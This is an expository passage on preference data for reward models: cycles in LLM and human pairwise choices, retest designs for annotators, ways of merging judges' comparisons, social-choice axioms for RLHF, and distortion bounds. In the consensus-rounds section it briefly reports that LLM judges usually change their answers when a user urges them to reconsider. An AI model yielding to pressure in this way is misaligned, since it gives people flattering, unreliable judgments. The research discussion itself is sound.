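A more recent paper, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), tested seven open models by repeatedly asking them to compare every pair among 50 items. The items were jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, US cities compared by population, and radioactive isotopes compared by half-life.

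Their test is less restrictive than Xing's because it doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry formula. They estimate an increasing curve, of any shape, that links the gap between two items' average win rates to the chance that one beats the other, then simulate from it. The test statistic is the average amount by which win rates fall short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires. To rule out prompt wording and answer order as causes, they repeat the test for each of eight combinations of the two. The excess over noise was significant in every case. The table gives the median excess for three of the models, in percentage points.

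| Model | City populations | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.02 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.3 | 9.2 |

The city column matters most for the dispute between noise and preference because cities have a true order by population, so any cycle there is an error, however often the model repeats it. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, placed Denver about third in some of its estimated rankings and 41st in its main one. Triads that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% overall. A test that finds a non-random pattern in cycles therefore does not show that the pattern is a preference.

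Chawla and colleagues explain the excess with a mixture, in which a model draws one of up to five rankings each time it answers. In most cases this predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ranking. They also fitted the mixture to human votes on the moral dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, while the second, with 26%, protected doctors and executives. Disagreement of this kind can create population cycles. But the votes are pooled, so the mixture can't distinguish people who disagree with one another from people who change their minds.

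### What psychologists found in individuals

Psychologists have data on repeated choices by the same person, which preference datasets lack. Tversky found cycles in the choices of some students, which is evidence that individual cycles can occur but not that they are common. He designed the gambles to produce cycles and kept only students who had shown the pattern in a pretest.

Tversky's data are noisy even with 20 choices per pair. One student's choice rates around a loop of three gambles totalled 215%. The maximum is 200% if every choice follows a transitive ranking, even if that ranking changes between choices. But the standard error of the total is about 17 percentage points, so noise could explain the excess. A stronger conclusion requires data from all ten pairs of gambles.

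In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They argued that researchers had often mistaken variability for intransitivity. If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time, the choices violate weak stochastic transitivity. A changing transitive ranking can still explain them, because the three percentages total 180%, below the 200% maximum for such rankings. Many of the datasets that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of cycles were compatible with this explanation.

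Compatibility is fairly weak evidence when there are few options. With three options, two thirds of all possible combinations of choice rates pass both the 200% test and its mirror image for the reverse cycle. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober later found evidence against changing rankings for some of Tversky's students, which suggests that a minority of people do have real cycles under certain conditions. Together, the studies favour variable but transitive preferences for most people. They used gambles and similar simple options, and people may judge long written answers differently.

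Variable rankings are still a problem for a reward model. In the 60% example, the log-odds around the loop sum to 1.22, and a Bradley–Terry model would give all three options the same score. Regenwetter and colleagues' conclusion is therefore better evidence that people are rational than that a scalar reward can represent their preferences.

### Data that would separate the explanations

To separate the three explanations, a developer needs the same person to judge the same responses to the same prompt more than once. Suppose annotators compare all three pairs among three responses to each of 300 prompts, and 30 of these sets of responses form a cycle. Several days later, the same annotators judge those 30 sets again, with the two responses in each pair shown in swapped positions. The developer then counts how many sets form a cycle in the same direction as before.

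| Source of the cycles | Chance that a cycle recurs | Expected number out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry noise | At most 12.5% | At most 4 |
| A transitive ranking drawn afresh for each choice | At most 30% | At most 9 |
| A real cycle, with each choice 90% reliable | 73% | 22 |

The first limit holds because Bradley–Terry noise produces cycles equally often in both directions. The second follows from the 200% rule, which limits the average of the three choice rates to two thirds. The test adds only 90 repeats to the original 900 comparisons. Its main weakness is that annotators who remember their earlier answers will repeat them, whatever caused the cycle.

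Detecting a cycle in a population's preferences requires many people to judge the same three responses. If the true majorities are two to one, about 32 people per pair are enough to put each majority two standard errors above an even split. If those majorities form a cycle but each person's own choices stay transitive when they repeat the comparisons, the cycle comes from combining different people's preferences. Differences between prompts can't be the cause, because everyone judges the same prompt.

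Some of the sets should have a known order. For example, annotators could judge three summaries, with zero, one and three false claims, on accuracy alone. A cycle that recurs on such a set is a stable mistake. If cycles recur just as often on these sets as on open-ended ones, the developer has little reason to treat the open-ended cycles as preferences.

The remaining sets should contain responses of similar quality, because Tversky's mechanism operates when options are close on the most important attribute. Close comparisons are also noisier, but the repeat allows for this. A developer trying to catch careless annotators would instead choose responses that differ clearly in quality.

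## Whether combining many judges removes disagreement or hides it

A developer can retest one annotator to separate a slip from a lasting preference, but reward models learn from many annotators. Decision analysts also combine judgments from several people, usually a panel of experts. If everyone is estimating the same thing and their mistakes are independent, the mistakes tend to cancel out when the answers are combined. But when people want different things, the combined answer is an average that may suit nobody and can hide their disagreement.

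### Averaging judgments or averaging scores

Analysts can merge the experts' matrices entry by entry and then score the merged matrix, or they can score each expert's matrix and then average the scores. To merge entries, they use a weighted geometric mean:

a*(i,j) = a₁(i,j)^λ₁ · a₂(i,j)^λ₂ · … · a_m(i,j)^λ_m

An ordinary average of the experts' comparisons would not work. If one expert calls A twice as good as B and another calls B twice as good as A, the average is 1.25 in both directions, so each item would be better than the other. Aczél and Saaty proved in 1983 that the weighted geometric mean, with weights λ that add up to 1, is the only reasonable way to combine them, according to Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2018) in *Boundary properties of the inconsistency of pairwise comparisons in group decisions*.

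If the analyst uses geometric means throughout, combining the experts' judgments before scoring the items gives the same result as scoring the items for each expert and then combining the scores. An item's log-score is the average of the log-judgments in its row, and it doesn't matter whether the analyst averages across the row or across the experts first.

Averaging experts' percentage scores can give a different winner from taking the geometric mean of their ratios. Suppose one expert calls A eight times as good as B, while two others prefer B, by factors of 2 and 3. The geometric mean puts A ahead by a factor of 1.10. In percentages, A's scores are 89%, 33% and 25%, which average 49%, so B wins. The results differ because the geometric mean gives more influence to the one expert with a very strong view.

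Averaging scores also requires each expert to compare enough pairs to score every item. Merging judgments does not, so it seems better suited to annotators who each see only a few pairs.

### How inconsistent a merged matrix can be

Brunelli and Fedrizzi worked out whether merging can make a group look more inconsistent than its members. The answer depends on the index.

| Index | Never above the worst member's | Never above the weighted average |
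|---|---|---|
| Saaty's consistency index | Yes | Yes |
| Geometric index | Yes | Yes |
| CI* | Yes | Yes |
| Koczkodaj's K | Yes | No |
| Barzilai's relative error | No | No |
| Harmonic index | No | No |

Merging experts' judgments cannot raise a triad's geometric index above the weighted average of their individual indices, because the index is proportional to the square of the loop sum. The merged loop sum is the weighted average of the experts' loop sums, and the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. The expert who answered 3, 2 and 1 has an index of 1.07, and the house-buying family has 0.40. Merging their judgments with equal weights gives 0.70, slightly below the average of 0.74. If the family's contradiction had run the other way around the loop, the two loop sums would have partly cancelled, and the merged index would have been only 0.04.

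The index K measures only the worst inconsistency in a set of comparisons, so it can stay high after experts' judgments are combined. In one of Brunelli and Fedrizzi's examples, an expert with an extreme preference cycle has a K of almost 1 and a perfectly consistent expert has a K of 0. Their merged matrix still has a K of 0.96.

Barzilai's relative error is the share of the squared log-judgments that no set of scores can explain. Merging judgments can raise this error above that of every member. In another example, two experts have relative errors of 33% and 54%, and their merged matrix has 67%. The experts disagree about one of the items, so merging cancels more of their preferences than of the contradictions within each expert's judgments.

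However inconsistent individual experts are, their merged judgments can be perfectly consistent by any useful index. Suppose one expert says that B is nine times as good as A, C nine times as good as B, and A nine times as good as C, and a second expert says the exact opposite. Each has a consistency ratio of about 6, sixty times Saaty's threshold of 0.1. Merging their judgments by geometric mean gives a matrix of 1s, which is perfectly consistent.

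Random answers cancel out in the same way. If ten people each answer three comparisons by picking values at random from Saaty's scale, their merged matrix passes the 0.1 consistency threshold about three times in four. With a hundred people it almost always passes. Brunelli and Fedrizzi therefore advise against treating a group's inconsistency as a measure of its members' inconsistency.

### Three consistent people who disagree

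Merging can also hide disagreement among people who make no errors. One example is the three annotators of the Condorcet paradox, each of whom considers every response twice as good as the one they rank just below it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Annotator 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Annotator 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The merged matrix is a perfectly consistent three-way tie, although the same people's majority votes form a cycle. Three annotators who saw no difference between the responses would produce the same matrix, so we can't tell from a low group index whether people agree.

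Analysts measure agreement separately from the combined judgment. Das and Kar define a consensus degree for fuzzy preference relations as 1 minus the average gap between two experts' preference degrees for the same pair. It is 0.68 for these annotators and 1 for three people who see no difference between the options.

The bounds in the table also assume that every expert judges every pair. Suppose annotator 1 compares only A with B, annotator 2 only B with C, and annotator 3 only C with A. Each calls the first response in their pair twice as good as the second, so the merged matrix contains a preference cycle and has a consistency ratio of 0.43, even though no annotator has contradicted themselves. If annotator 2 had compared A with B, annotator 3 B with C, and annotator 1 C with A, the cycle would have run in the opposite direction and been stronger. When each annotator sees only a few pairs,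 as in most crowd work, part of the group's inconsistency depends on which annotator got which pair.

### Weighting experts by consistency

Analysts can use the weights λ to give consistent experts more influence. The geometric index is a residual variance, and the usual statistical rule for combining independent estimates is to weight each by one over its variance. Under that rule, the expert with an index of 1.07 would get 27% of the weight and the family, with an index of 0.40, would get 73%.

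This rule is optimal only if everyone is estimating the same true scores. When people disagree, it can determine the ranking for reasons unrelated to the responses. If annotator 1 above gets a weight of 0.4 and the others get 0.3 each, the merged scores are 2.14 for A, 2.00 for B and 1.87 for C, which is annotator 1's own ranking. Even a slight advantage in weight has this effect.

Someone who judges only by length looks consistent, so these weights can also shrink the influence of a more careful minority. Suppose six annotators rank answers mainly by length and have an index of 0.1 each, while four weigh accuracy against kindness and have an index of 0.4 each. The four make up 40% of the panel but get only 14% of the weight. Their view may be unusual and harder to apply evenly without being mistaken. Filtering out inconsistent annotators goes further and gives them a weight of zero.

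Most preference datasets couldn't support such weights anyway, because one annotator's comparisons rarely form a loop and everyone would get a perfect index.

### Consensus rounds

A moderator can seek agreement without calculating a compromise, by repeatedly showing experts the group's view and inviting them to revise until their answers are close enough. The benefit comes from what the experts learn between rounds. For example, one expert may have missed a false citation that another noticed.

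Das and Kar replace the moderator with a program that suggests revisions. In their example, four experts judge four alternatives, with an initial consensus degree of 0.74 and an average consistency of 0.93. The program combines the two scores, giving consensus 65% of the weight, and tries random changes until the combined score reaches 0.89. Consensus rises to 0.91 and consistency falls to 0.87.

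The suggested revisions are more troubling than the small loss of consistency. Experts 2 and 3 had preferred the second alternative to the fourth, with degrees of 0.7 and 0.6, and completion had given expert 1 a degree of 0.77. Only expert 4, at 0.2, preferred the fourth. The program suggested degrees of 0.07, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.00, which would move the other three experts to expert 4's side. The formula does not favour one point of agreement over another.

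A gain in consistency after a consensus round is also weak evidence of better judgment. Brunelli and Fedrizzi note that, for the indices in the table that stay below the worst member's value, the most inconsistent expert at first becomes more consistent simply by moving towards the group.

Consensus rounds need identifiable people who can return to revise their answers, and most crowdworkers have moved on by then. The rounds could work with a small panel of doctors or lawyers who label difficult prompts, provided the developer keeps both the first and the revised answers. LLM judges are easy to query again, but Wu found that they usually change their answers when a user urges them to reconsider, so their agreement after a round might only result from that pressure.

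### What majorities can expect from a reward model

Reward modelling pools annotators by default, because the Bradley–Terry loss adds up all comparisons regardless of who made them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, object that fitting scores this way treats people as noisy observers of one truth, when they may have legitimate differences in values. They suggest judging reward models by the axioms of social choice theory, the study of voting rules. Four of these matter here:

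- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score.
- **Majority consistency:** if more than half the people rank a response first, it gets the top score.
- **Condorcet consistency:** if a response beats each of the others by majority vote, it gets the top score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores follow it.

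When every pair has equally many votes and each response can have any score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. This rule satisfies Pareto optimality but can fail the other three axioms. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and B beats C unanimously. The average win rate is 60% for A and 70% for B, so the fit ranks B first, with scores of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, although most annotators consider A the best response.

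In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why reward models work well despite such failures. They prove that if exactly one annotator judges each pair, the fitted reward model satisfies Condorcet and pairwise majority consistency. Every win rate is then either 0 or 1, so ranking by average win rate is the same as counting wins. They consider this condition realistic because a second label on every pair would double the cost.

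The theorem offers limited reassurance because the "majority" on each pair is one person. In the example above, suppose a different randomly chosen annotator judges each pair. A then wins both its comparisons on 36% of prompts, and B wins both on 40%. On the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. The fit follows the labels every time, yet it puts B first more often than A. If one annotator judged all three pairs, A would come first on 60% of prompts. But a network that treats similar prompts alike would effectively pool the votes again and favour B.

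When each pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing them with one majority label. They prove that this satisfies all four axioms when everyone ranks all the responses and the model can give each response any score. A would have two majority wins, B one and C none. However, a 51% majority would count as much as a unanimous vote.

### Shared features weaken the guarantees

A real reward model computes scores from features, which makes even Pareto optimality hard to guarantee. Ge and colleagues prove that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the Bradley–Terry fit can rank B above A even when everyone prefers A to B.

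In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show how this happens with a small example that has one person and a limit on the total size of the weights. We can read its two features as length and accuracy, and suppose the person gives accuracy five times as much weight as length.

| Response | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
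| C | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The only annotator ranks A first, C second and B third. A differs from B and C mainly in length, and these large differences dominate the loss. The fit therefore gives length about 40 times as much weight as accuracy and places C below B, contradicting the annotator. With several annotators, no explicit limit on the weights is necessary. When they disagree about a comparison, a large score gap increases the loss on the labels that go against it, which keeps the weights small.

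A more flexible model doesn't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for one-hidden-layer networks of any fixed width of two or more, given suitable limits on the parameters. For quadratic rewards, the counterexample needs three voters and eight responses. Changing the data works better, because a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, under some further assumptions, if the differences between compared responses are equally large and point evenly in all directions. It can still violate pairwise majority consistency.

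Hundreds of annotators rarely all agree, so these results matter more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Hollender and Kraiczy apply them in this way.

Another option is to impose the axioms directly. Ge and colleagues build a ranking from majority wins while respecting every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) turns the requirements into a linear program whose solutions all satisfy the four axioms. Both approaches require data on who agrees with whom on each pair, and a typical dataset has too few votes to show this.

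### Merging responses instead of people

A reward model can also hide disagreement by treating different responses as the same. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a model's excess loss, which is its loss above that of a model that knew every choice probability, into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the representation merges responses that people treat differently. The agreement cost arises when no scores can fit the probabilities that remain.

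In their example, as in the Condorcet paradox, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A representation that distinguishes all three responses has no embedding loss, but the best scores are equal, which leaves an agreement cost of 0.057 per comparison. A coarser representation might merge A with C. B then wins 50% of its comparisons against the merged pair on average, which equal scores fit perfectly. The agreement cost falls to zero, but the embedding loss rises to 0.057, so the total is unchanged.

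Dong and colleagues find that embedding loss falls and agreement cost rises as the representation gets more detailed, both in synthetic data and in people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. They report that the sum of the two is often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and conclude that the richest representation may not be the best.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because in their theory each finer representation keeps all the information in the coarser one. A score function can ignore the extra detail, so the lowest achievable total on the same data cannot rise. If the measured total does rise, the likely causes are limited data or imperfect fitting. Splitting the total into embedding loss and agreement cost is more useful for diagnosis. A high embedding loss suggests that a better representation would help, while a high agreement cost means that a larger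 network with a single score won't.

### When comparisons hide how much people care

Pooled comparisons also lose information about how much an outcome matters to each person. Gölz and colleagues assume that every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and compares responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, which multiplies utility differences by a number β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy it trains.

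Suppose β = 5, and 20% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response, while the remaining 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. Every response, including A, then wins almost exactly half its comparisons, even though A's average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can identify A, however many users take part.

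For this reason no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The limit is about 2.5 for β = 5. If people choose correctly 95% of the time when the utility difference is as large as possible, β is 2.9 and the limit is 1.6. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, achieves this limit.

Training on a single reward can do much worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in β. The example users below follow the structure of the proof and show what goes wrong at β = 5.

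| Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose response C is clearly better than A and B, but the starting model almost never writes it and the KL penalty keeps it rare, so the choice that matters is between A and B. People prefer A to B 71% of the time. But if C appears in the comparison data 200 times as often as A or B, the rewards fitted to A and B depend mostly on how often each beats C. B beats C in 3.6% of their comparisons and A beats C in 3.2%, so B gets the higher reward. The trained policy then writes B, which gives users less than a sixth of the utility they would get from A.

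The example works only because the comparisons concern a response that the model rarely writes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, argue that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the compared responses and the model's own, rather than from reward-based training. They analyse training with clipped rewards, which limits how large a reward can be. In a representative case, distortion under clipping grows roughly in proportion to β times the mismatch measured on a logarithmic scale. If the compared responses come from the starting model, distortion is at most proportional to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

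Developers can largely avoid the worst case by collecting comparisons of their own model's responses. Using public datasets of other models' answers is riskier. The remaining loss comes from not knowing how strongly people prefer one response to another, and collecting more votes of the same kind can't reduce it. Asking people how strong their preferences are might reduce it, if "much better" meant the same thing to everyone.

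### Keeping groups separate

Once a developer has pooled the comparisons, it may be impossible to recover who preferred what. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so the pooled comparisons look the same. But B would be a safe compromise in the first population, where it is everyone's second choice, and divisive in the second, where half the people rank it first and half rank it last.

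Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove that pooled comparisons cannot in general show what share of people rank each response first. The comparisons do set an upper limit, because that share cannot exceed the response's lowest win rate against any rival. The paper's method uses such limits to produce each response at least roughly in proportion to its support, so that a 51% majority doesn't determine every answer.

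A developer who knows something about each user doesn't need to pool everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that can respond differently to members of different groups, which may overlap. The policy matches, for every group at once, the best worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population. Each user makes only one comparison. The data required grows slowly with the number of groups, but the total sample must be larger if some groups are small.

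A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst cases, though comparing four coffees is much simpler than comparing open-ended answers. The developer has to choose the groups before training and know which ones a user belongs to when the model answers. The method still hides any disagreement that cuts across all the chosen groups.
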